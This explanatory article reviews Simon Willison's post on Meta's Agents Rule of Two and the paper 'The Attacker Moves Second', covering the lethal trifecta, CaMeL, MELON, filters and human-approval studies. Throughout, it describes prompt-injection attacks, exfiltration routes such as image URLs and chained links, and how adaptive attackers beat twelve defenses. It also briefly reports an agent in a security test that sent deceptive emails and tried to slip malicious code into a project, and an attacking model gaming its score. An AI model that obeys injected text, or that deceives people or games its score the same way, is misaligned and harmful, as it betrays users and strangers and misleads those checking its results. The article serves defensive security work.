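# Simon Willison on Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" and "The Attacker Moves Second"

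## Prompt injection and the argument of Willison's November 2025 post

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. The attacker puts instructions into something the software will read, such as an email or a web page, and the software follows them against its user's wishes. On 2 November 2025 the developer and blogger Simon Willison reviewed two publications on the problem in *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a design rule that limits which capabilities an AI system may combine in a single session. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, describes attacks that got past all twelve of the published defenses tested, with success rates above 90% against most. Willison concluded that there would be no reliable defense any time soon, and that Meta's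 rule was the best practical advice in the meantime.

Willison is an independent open-source developer who co-created the Django web framework and has blogged since 2002, according to his *About me* page. He named prompt injection but did not discover it. Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter on 11 September 2022, and Willison proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

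### How an LLM comes to follow a stranger's instructions

Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text from English to French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give the translation as "Haha pwned!!", which GPT-3 did. It gave the same reply when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick it.

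The developer of a translation service might write an instruction, paste the customer's text underneath and send both to an LLM. An LLM treats everything in its input as one stream, so the customer's text can override the developer's instruction even when the software has no bug in the ordinary sense.

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because programmers already knew a similar mistake, SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can delete a table. Programs can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped that LLMs might get a similar separation, with one input for instructions and another for data. In April 2023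 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

Developers label the parts of a prompt with tags for the system's instructions, the user's words and the model's own reasoning, but these labels are weak. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on the style of a passage than on its tag, so a model can mistake a user's text for its own private reasoning if the text is written in that style. Willison discusses their research in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026), the running archive of his notes. When the researchers reworded such attacks in ways that kept the meaning and that a human reader would hardly notice, the average success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%.

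A hijacked translation does little harm, but prompt injection becomes a serious problem with agents. An agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as email, a browser or a code runner, that it can use to act for a user. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, in the same stream as the user's request.

Willison's standard illustration, which he used in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript* (2023), is an imaginary email assistant called Marvin that can search a mailbox, summarize messages and send replies. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the latest mail, and a stranger has sent a message telling Marvin to search for password-reset emails, forward them to the stranger and delete the evidence. Marvin has to read the message to summarize it, so the model's input then contains two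 sets of instructions, and the model can't reliably distinguish the owner's from the stranger's. The stranger needs only the owner's email address, not a password or access to the owner's computer.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Nasr and colleagues describe a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. In a March 2024 post in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison wrote that the most common harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. He also warned against buying a jailbreak filter to stop injections. A request for a napalm recipe looks bad wherever it appears, but a request to forward the latest sales figures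 is normal office correspondence and is an attack only because of who wrote it. However, a jailbreak technique will sometimes also get an injection past a defense. Nasr and colleagues tested defenses against both.

### The lethal trifecta

By 2025 Willison had spent nearly three years explaining all this to developers, and he describes the results as frustrating. His most successful attempt was *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a post of 16 June 2025. An agent has the trifecta when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can steal the private data from such an agent.

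The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. If the agent reads only text that its owner trusts, the attacker has no way to give it orders. If it has no private data, the attacker can give orders but has nothing to steal. If it has both the data and the hostile orders but no channel to the outside, it may collect the secrets as the attacker asks, but it can't send them out.

In practice, the weak point is the channel for exfiltration, the sending of private data out of a system to an attacker. Exfiltration does not require a tool for sending messages. An agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen text into the address. In January 2026, Willison reported this problem in Superhuman, a commercial email product. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one message caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some financial,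 legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman had allowed images to load from Google's documents domain, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form there will store data that arrives as part of an image request. The company fixed the problem. The user can also serve as the channel. In a December 2023 interview, Willison described an injection that shows a fake error message with instructions to paste scrambled text, which encodes the private data, into the attacker's website.

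Two of the three parts are not enough for an attack, but a developer has to be sure that the third is absent. Willison lists well over a dozen affected products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, and says that vendors have mostly fixed them by blocking the route out for stolen data. No vendor can do this for users who assemble agents from other people's tools. A single tool can also supply all three parts. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes that outsiders can see.

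The trifecta covers only data theft. If the stranger had asked Marvin only to delete every email, no data would have left the system, but the owner would still have lost the emails. The trifecta also doesn't cover purchases, altered files or messages sent in the owner's name. Willison acknowledged this gap in November 2025, and it is a large part of why he welcomed Meta's rule.

### Why 99% is a failing grade

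All of this would matter less if a filter could catch hostile instructions before the model acted on them, and many companies sell filters meant to do this. Willison objected to this approach long before the trifecta, most fully in the May 2023 talk, where he argued that 99% is a failing grade in application security. A filter that stops 99% of attacks would be excellent against random faults, but attackers keep trying until they find the 1% that works. If programmers had settled for a 99% cure for SQL injection, he argued, no database would be safe.

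Suppose each prompt injection attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Then an attacker who makes *n* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, which mostly helps the attacker, who can revise wording that nearly worked. But if the 1% that get through all depend on a trick this attacker never thinks of, all 500 attempts will fail.

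A second model used as a guard is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it has to read the hostile text too. Soon after prompt injection was named, Marco Buono wrote a prompt that asked a model to inspect another model's work for signs of injection. The text under inspection included a line asking the inspecting model to report that all was well, and it did so.

The most disputable part of the principle is the assumption that attackers can try many times with little difficulty. A company that runs a service centrally can watch for attacks and block them. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, made this point about the company's Atlas browser in October 2025, while conceding that prompt injection remained unsolved and that adversaries would devote heavy resources to it. Willison liked the monitoring, which should stop each new attack soon after it appears, though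 it doesn't protect the first victims. He saw Stuckey's remark about well-funded adversaries as the reason not to depend on guardrails.

Willison wanted a restriction that did not depend on a model's judgment. In April 2025, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, he praised a Google DeepMind design as the first he had seen presented as offering strong guarantees. Suppose a user asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. One model sees the request but never the email, and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the message. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Because the address came from an email, which a stranger may have written, the software sends the reminder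 only if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise asks the user. The tracking is new. Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023, but DeepMind's researchers showed that in his version a hostile email could still substitute the attacker's address for Bob's. They did not present CaMeL as a complete solution. Someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and people who are constantly asked for approval begin to say yes to everything.

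### The argument of the post

Such was Willison's position when the two publications reached him on the same weekend. Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had dated their paper 10 October 2025. Meta published its rule on 31 October, and Willison's review followed on 2 November. He does not set his reasoning out formally, but it runs like this:

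1. Published defenses fail against determined attackers who adapt to them.
2. Reliable defenses are not close.
3. Developers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and design their systems to limit the damage.
4. The best practical guide to doing so is the Rule of Two, under which an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally.

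*The Attacker Moves Second* gives direct evidence only that existing defenses failed. Nasr and colleagues did not infer that future ones would fail too, and they hoped that tougher testing would make reliable defenses more likely. Willison replied that he did not share their optimism, given how totally the defenses had failed. The failure of twelve defenses does not prove that the next one will fail, so much of his pessimism must rest on other grounds. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published four days after he named the attack, he admitted that he had no idea how to beat it reliably, and three years of other people's proposals had not changed his mind. Models also still could not reliably tell whose words they were reading, which is the cause of the problem.

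The advice to limit the damage predates both publications. In the December 2023 interview, Willison told developers to assume that an attacker who gets text into a system can trigger any action available to the model, and to keep the "blast radius" small. This advice is hard to fault even for someone who expects a fix in two years, because people are deploying agents now.

The post gives the least support for choosing Meta's rule in particular. If filters fail, that is a reason to restrict what agents can do, but it is equally a reason to build something like CaMeL, and the post doesn't compare the two. Willison says the rule is a clear way to think about a system's design and that, by including changes of state, it covers the harms the trifecta misses. Practicality is probably a large part of its appeal to him, since a developer can check an agent against three properties in an afternoon,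 whereas CaMeL needs a custom interpreter and a set of policies. He also qualified his endorsement in an update to the post, objecting that untrustworthy input plus the ability to change state can do harm even without private data.

That leaves two of Willison's judgments to test against what has happened since. The first is that the Rule of Two is the best practical advice for building secure agents while defenses remain unreliable. The second is that reliable defenses will not appear "any time soon", though he gave no date. If the second is wrong, the rule is no longer needed, because Meta offers it only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Even if Willison is right about the defenses, the Rule of Two may not be the best advice in the meantime.

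## Meta's Agents Rule of Two and the dispute over its "safe" pairs

The Rule of Two applies to one session at a time. A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context window, the text that the model has in front of it. Within a session, Meta wrote, an agent must have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
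- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent changes state when its action has a lasting effect, such as deleting a file, sending a message or making a purchase. B is also broad, since Meta's diagram lists company secrets, production settings and source code under it, along with users' private data. An agent that needs all three properties in one session may still run, but only if a person approves its actions or the developer provides "another reliable means of validation".

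Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically". Ordinary software is meant to enforce the restriction, for example by blocking a network connection, so the restriction should hold even after an attacker has fooled the model.

Meta adapted the three properties from Willison's lethal trifecta and took the name from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium has had a similar guideline, *The Rule Of 2*, since 2019, and Willison linked to it in August 2025 after Alex Russell pointed out its resemblance to the trifecta. It allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a mistake in handling memory can let an attacker take over the program. Chrome's security team will generally reject a new feature that combines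 all three. An engineer who has to process images from strangers can write the code in a safer language or run it in a sandbox, an isolated process with few privileges.

The analogy is looser than the names suggest. A matches Chromium's untrustworthy inputs, and B and C are roughly its high privilege split in two, but the counterpart of the unsafe language is the LLM itself. A Chrome engineer can remove the flaw and keep the feature by switching to a safe language. Agent developers have no safe LLM to switch to, so to follow Meta's rule they have to take something away from the agent.

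### Email-Bot, with one property removed at a time

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant much like Willison's Marvin. An attacker sends a spam email with instructions for Email-Bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because Email-Bot reads the spam (A), can open the rest of the inbox (B) and can send mail to anyone (C).

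To remove A, the developer lets Email-Bot process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objected that attackers often take over real accounts and write to the owner's contacts. In his notes on Meta's post, the security researcher Michael Bargury raised the more basic problem that the inbox is both the untrusted data and the private data, and it isn't clear how software should tell which emails are which.

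Removing B means running Email-Bot without access to sensitive data or systems, for instance in a test environment. An attacker could then take complete control of it and gain nothing. Evoke Security pointed out that it would also be of little use as an email assistant.

The version without C is probably the one most people would want. Email-Bot can read everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, so it still has a limited form of C. Meta applies similar limits to its hypothetical travel assistant, which can book and pay once the user confirms, and can visit only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. Bargury liked this approach, which restricts what a tool will accept without removing the tool.

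The developer then has to get the narrowing exactly right. Anthropic had put a similar restriction on its assistant Claude, and in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around it. Claude's page-fetching tool would open only addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. The restriction was deterministic, but because it allowed those links, a hostile page could offer Claude a series of them and have it spell out private details through the ones it followed. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

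Meta's example of an agent without A is an internal coding agent that can change live production systems. The developer filters everything the agent reads by author. Bargury thought this would be very difficult for code because most code changes have no cryptographic signature to prove who wrote them.

An agent doesn't have to keep the same two properties for a whole session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C and browses the web without access to private data. When it later gains access to internal systems, the software disables its communication. Communication then has to stay disabled, because any hostile text from the web is still in the context window and restoring communication would complete the trifecta. Meta mentions only communication here, but C also includes changing state. The agent would also have to lose the ability to change the internal systems, or hostile text could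 still cause it to delete them.

Starting a new session clears the context window but not the files or notes the agent wrote earlier. Bargury asked whether C covers an agent's internal state. He guessed that it doesn't, but thought it would need to for agents with a persistent scratch pad. Suppose an agent with A and C copies a hostile sentence into its notes, and the next day a fresh session with B and C reads them. Unless the developer counts the notes as untrustworthy input, the attack succeeds even though both sessions nominally comply with the rule.

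Meta admits that the rule has several limits. It doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against less serious results of prompt injection such as misinformation in an answer. Developers still need to follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its job requires. Users may click through a warning without reading it. Some of the agents people most want fit the rule badly, such as those that work in the background with nobody to approve their actions.

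### Untrustworthy input and the power to act

Willison welcomed the rule because property C includes changing state, which the trifecta leaves out. Even an Email-Bot that could delete mail but not send it would have all three properties, so under the rule it could not run unsupervised.

Meta's original diagram labeled every overlap between two properties "safe". That is correct for data theft, which requires all three parts of the trifecta, but damage requires only hostile instructions (A) and the power to carry them out (C). Willison raised this objection in an update to his post, adding that an exception for the combination of A and C would undermine the simplicity of the rule.

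A volunteer-run encyclopedia might use an agent to tidy its pages. The agent reads edits that anyone can submit, and it can rewrite or delete articles. Everything on the site is public, so there is nothing to steal. The agent therefore has only A and C, a pair that Meta had marked "safe". An attacker could still submit an edit containing an instruction to change the doses in every article about medicines, and the agent could carry it out.

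Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied in the Hacker News thread about Willison's post that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can change state and communicate freely, but not with any system that matters to its user's security. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox and one isolated from production. On this reading, the encyclopedia is a sensitive system, so the agent that edits it has all three properties and needs supervision.

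Meta's original text already supported Ayzenberg's reading. Its wording of B includes "sensitive systems", and its Email-Bot without B runs in a test environment. But the reply removes the exception only by definition. If an agent with A and C does serious harm, whatever it harmed counts as sensitive, so the agent also had B. The developer still has to decide which systems are sensitive, and the rule gives little help. A developer who considers a public website harmless will make the same mistake as before.

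Ayzenberg's definition also covers only what matters to the agent's user. Meta's example of an agent with A and C is a research assistant that uses a sandboxed browser with no saved logins to fill in forms and send many requests to arbitrary web addresses. Its user has little to lose, but the people who receive the forms may have more. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had internet access. Willison reported that one of them tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project and sent deceptive emails to people connected with it. Nobody had injected instructions into this agent and its attempts failed, but it apparently needed no private data to make them.

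Meta changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg, who co-wrote the post, called the criticism of the old label "100% valid" in the thread. He described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst consequences of prompt injection, not a sufficient level of security.

If B includes everything an attacker could damage, then the power to change something important counts as both B and C. For this kind of harm, the rule is then about only two things, untrusted text and that power. Tim Kellogg (2025) proposed a rule of this form in *MCP Colors*, the day after Willison's post. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting tools to agents.) He labels a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted content and blue if it performs a critical action, and an agent may not have both red and blue tools. Kellogg left out private data because his own agents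 always handle it. Deleting an email is blue, and so is sending one to the chief executive, which could be very embarrassing even though it leaks nothing.

Willison linked to the proposal on 4 November 2025 and called it a neat way to think about prompt injection. It handles the encyclopedia agent correctly, since strangers' edits are red and rewriting articles is blue. It is also easy to apply because the developer can consider one tool at a time. Kellogg had an LLM label about 200 tools using his written criteria. He still had to decide what counts as critical, but had to do so openly for each tool.

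The system's drawback is its strictness. A tool that can load any web page is red because of what it brings in, and arguably also blue, because the address it requests can carry private data out. An agent that handles private data couldn't have such a tool. Kellogg suggests that people, or perhaps another LLM, might review a piece of text and remove its red label, and that a colleague's scale of one to five could replace the plain colors. Either change would make the system more usable, but would also bring back judgments about how far to trust a text, which attackers can exploit.

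### Other objections from Hacker News

Several people in the Hacker News thread doubted that an agent with only two of the properties would be much use. ares623 thought much of the value of LLMs to the general public depends on having all three, and argued that a person who has to approve a large number of actions will end up approving everything, which in effect gives the agent its third property back. Another commenter replied that someone who only checks an agent's work can still get far more done. A third, wj, suggested having an ordinary program run the process. The program asks the LLM only to analyze the input and return an answer in a fixed format, then checks the answer and takes the action itself. An injection could still corrupt the answer, but it couldn't make the program take an action its developer hadn't included.

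Meta's own personal agent, Muse, gives the complaint some support. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse connects to the user's email, calendar and financial apps and acts for the user, so by the rule's definitions it appears to need A, B and C. Meta runs Muse in an isolated virtual machine, and a monitor called Sentinel checks everything that leaves the machine. If no existing policy permits an action, Sentinel asks the user. Singleton, a Meta vice president quoted in an article carried by the site fast-feed, said that these requests reach the user without passing through the model, to protect against prompt injection.

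A user called jFriedensreich preferred to track tainted data. If an agent reads untrusted text and then writes a file, the file becomes untrusted too, as does anything another agent later derives from it. This would catch the hostile sentence in the agent's notes. Willison pointed to CaMeL, which tracks data this way, and jFriedensreich asked what the Rule of Two added to it. Willison replied that he thought the rule was a step forward "purely as a communication tool" to help people understand the problem. That is a much smaller claim than "best practical advice", although the two are compatible if developers mostly lack a clear picture of the risk.

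Taint spreads to a company's own data. In the same thread, wj asked whether a company could trust its own customer database. Willison answered that anything an attacker might be able to add to is untrusted, including a database that takes entries from a form. wj replied that, in practice, this makes any customer database that has ever stored an email untrusted, though it may be the source the business trusts most. This is also awkward for the Rule of Two, because if nearly everything a company holds counts as untrustworthy input, its agents always have A, which leaves only a choice between B and C.

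ArcHound, drawing on experience of security discussions inside companies, worried that managers could seize on the word "safe" in the diagram, especially if doing so saved money. Meta's new label partly addresses this, but it won't stop people from treating two out of three as good enough.

### How well people approve

Meta reported no experiment with its rule, and nobody seems to have published a controlled test of agents built to it since. How many attacks the rule prevents and how much less useful it makes agents remain unmeasured. The nearest work concerns agents that separate reading from acting. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a design in which one agent explores untrusted material and sends short, limited hints to a second agent, which performs the privileged actions. Some information from the untrusted text still reaches the second agent, so this is not a test of the Rule of Two.

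The evidence on the exception for human approval is discouraging. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. For the study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most such requests, blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

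The testers caught only six commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. They also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since even fresh testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands. Asking people less often would probably help, but not nearly enough.

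Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it sells Claude Code and published the figures in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and people might take more care with their own files. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players decide whether to approve agents' commands. Over 40,000 plays, they did much better than Anthropic's testers, presumably because they were looking for threats. But they also blocked many harmless commands, including a routine one that clears out old build files, which they refused 45% of the time. An agent whose commands were refused this often would get little done.

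The kind of request may also matter. Anthropic found that in real use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People must reject some plans as a matter of taste, but the rejections do suggest that they read the plans. A draft email is more like a plan than a technical command, so Email-Bot's owner might do better than the testers did. The owner would still have to notice what was wrong with the draft, and a hijacked model can write a plausible one.

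Meta's exception also allows "another reliable means of validation", but auto mode probably doesn't qualify because it missed 11% of the commands. Willison pointed out this miss rate the day after Anthropic's article appeared. He fully accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He said that in his own work he would put more effort into running agents with no access to data or tools that could do harm.

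## What "The Attacker Moves Second" tested and what it showed

A real attacker facing a check like Anthropic's auto mode would disguise a dangerous command, see whether the check caught it and try again. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers should test every defense against this kind of attacker, and that most people working on LLM defenses no longer do.

The usual test is a static attack, a fixed text written in advance and reused against every defense. An adaptive attacker keeps revising the text based on how the particular defense responds. When Nasr and colleagues tried a standard static attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defense added, it succeeded in 0% of cases, while their adaptive attack succeeded in 75%. Anyone who had run only the static test would have concluded that the model didn't need a defense.

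### Why the attacker gets to know the defense

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how a system is designed, as security researchers have since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military cryptography in 1883. They also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't count a defense as secure in this sense if a cluster of processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

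*The Attacker Moves Second* takes this lesson from a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. Researchers kept publishing defenses that others soon broke with variants of simple, known attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defenses, even though the developers of those defenses had tried to test them adaptively. Developers are tempted to stop looking for weaknesses once their defense seems to hold.

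Against image classifiers, algorithms that need little compute find attacks far better than people do. Text is harder for algorithms because a small change in wording can change a model's behavior unpredictably. One well-known method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a suffix of only 20 tokens (word fragments). Skilled people still do better by trial and error, so Nasr and colleagues used both algorithms and people.

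### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks in "The Attacker Moves Second" follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by how close they come to the goal, selects the promising ones and uses them to update the next round of proposals. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defense robust if it fails against any version of this loop.

The gradient version uses the model's internals to calculate which token changes would make the attacker's desired output more likely. "The Attacker Moves Second" found such attacks unreliable on text and used this one against only one defense.

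In the reinforcement learning version, a second LLM with no safety training writes the attacks. It gets five tries per session, seeing the target's response and a score after each, and runs 32 sessions for each case. Training then adjusts its weights to favor attacks that scored well. The researchers also gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defense. The attacking LLM sometimes learned to raise its score without achieving anything, for example by repeating a string many times, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

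In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight variations on earlier attempts, another LLM rates the results from one to ten, and the better candidates become the starting point for the next round. Each case allowed up to 800 queries, though progress usually stopped after 100 to 200. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy, so the defenses mostly failed against known tricks applied persistently.

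The fourth version replaces the algorithm with people, who competed in an online contest.

### The twelve defenses

Ten of the defenses target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. This doesn't help much if the hostile text is presented as a step toward fulfilling that request.

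Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign retrain the model. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) put untrusted text in a separate, labeled part of the input and train the model to ignore instructions there. One training example asks for a recipe and supplies the name of a dish, followed by an unrelated question about the history of yoga. The training rewards giving the recipe over answering the question. It uses only simple, fixed injections like this one. Chen and colleagues reported that static attacks on the resulting agent succeeded 1.9% of the time, and they presented the work as an initial step, not a solution. Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. They note that image classifiers trained on fixed attacks failed in the same way, and that training gave real protection only when researchers generated new attacks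 against the model as it learned.

Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that label text as safe or hostile. The attacks that beat them often looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch those attacks would also block a lot of harmless mail.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked the model.

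Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defenses on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks while an attacker injects instructions to do something else. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Defense | Base model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini |
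|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Meta-SecAlign (training) | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 5% | 96% | not applicable |
| Prompt Guard (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 81% |
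| Model Armor (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (secret knowledge) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. In the chart Willison reproduced, the static attack's success rate against Model Armor is also 0%, which conflicts with the 28% in the detailed results.

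The other four defenses did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The figure for Data Sentinel, about 80%, is instead the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same with no defense. Because the tests and goals differ so much, Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the defenses. Their paper is on the program of USENIX Security 2026, an academic security conference.

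On Gemini, the two prompting defenses made almost no difference against the search attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such defenses make a model no more robust, but their GPT-5 Mini results don't quite fit this, since Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The drop could be luck, because each case got only one run of the search and results varied a lot between runs. The team believes a larger search budget would produce a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible given how the search works, but they didn't test it.

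Some of the filters that did best against static attacks also interfered most with the agent's ordinary work. Gemini completed 74% of the benchmark's ordinary user tasks with no defense, 59% with Model Armor, and 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. Prompt Guard lowered that rate by only about two percentage points, but it stopped very few attacks.

Two of these defenses come from Meta, which also published the Rule of Two. Chen and Zharmagambetov worked at Meta's FAIR laboratory, and Prompt Guard is one of Meta's security tools. Three weeks after the date on Nasr and colleagues' paper, Meta listed Prompt Guard among the products that complement its rule. The two positions are compatible, because Nasr and colleagues also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks, and Meta's rule is meant to hold when filters fail. The risk is that a developer will treat such a filter as the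 "reliable means of validation" that lets an agent run with all three properties. Meta says it is researching ways for oversight agents and its LlamaFirewall platform to eventually provide that validation.

### MELON, before and after the attacker knew about it

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a hijacked agent's actions no longer depend much on what its user asked for. Suppose a user asks when a meeting starts, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. MELON runs the agent on that entry twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral one, such as to summarize the text. If both runs try to email the stranger, the calendar entry must have prompted the attempt, and MELON stops the agent.

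Zhu and colleagues tried four static attacks. On average, these succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o 16.06% of the time with no defense and 0.24% of the time with MELON. On Llama 3.3 70B, MELON lowered the rate from 28.5% to 1.27%.

They also offered a mathematical guarantee. Suppose MELON makes *n* extra runs, each with a different neutral request, and raises the alarm if their average similarity to the real run exceeds a threshold *θ*. If *μ* is the expected similarity during an attack, the probability of missing the attack is at most e<sup>−2*n*(*μ* − *θ*)²</sup>. With *μ* = 0.7, *θ* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, that bound is about 0.0003. But the guarantee holds only if *μ* is greater than *θ*, and the attacker writes the text that determines *μ*.

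Nasr and colleagues first ran their search attack against MELON on Llama without giving the attacking LLM any information about the defense. The attack succeeded 76% of the time because it happened to find texts that triggered the hostile action only in the real run. The researchers then simulated an attacker who had read the MELON paper and knew the implementation. The attacking LLM quickly learned to add a condition that made the agent obey the injection during the user's task but not when summarizing. This kept the two runs from matching, and the success rate rose to 95%.

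Adaptation doesn't explain all of the jump from 1.27% to 95%. In Nasr and colleagues' test cases, a static attack beat MELON on Llama 23% of the time. Zhu and colleagues had also assumed an attacker who can't see the agent's inputs or outputs, while the search attack got feedback after every attempt. But an attacker can get that feedback by building a copy of the system, and MELON's design is public.

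### What the human contest's 100% means

People also beat MELON, with 69 successful injections. The contest had more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, each pairing an ordinary user task with an attacker's task from AgentDojo. Contestants wrote text for the agent to find, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so people kept refining attacks that already worked.

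The reported success rate was 100%, but this counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it once. Most submissions failed. Against MELON, the share that worked ranged from 0.0% to 2.4%, depending on the model. The 0.0% is presumably rounded, since Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON cut the share from 11.1% to 0.4%. This made attacks much harder, but someone still got through, as one would expect from Willison's 99% argument.

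On most models, a larger share of submissions succeeded against Prompt Guard and Spotlighting than against the same task with no defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded against Prompt Guard, compared with 9.3% against the undefended agent. A filter probably doesn't help an attacker, so the contestants may have had more practice by the time they faced the defended agents.

The contest and the automated tests shared 29 scenarios. People collectively broke all of them, and the search attack broke 69%. This comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them attacked each scenario and the search had one run. Only three individuals attempted all 29. The best broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search attack.

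Willison wrote that the human attackers scored 100%, "defeating all defenses". That is too broad if it means all twelve. The appendix with the contest results lists five defenses: MELON, Prompt Guard, Prompt Sandwiching, Spotlighting and Protect AI. Elsewhere, Nasr and colleagues mark eight as tested by people, but even by that count, nobody in the contest attacked RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ or Data Sentinel. Automated attacks defeated those four, so Willison was still right that all twelve failed.

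### The designs left out

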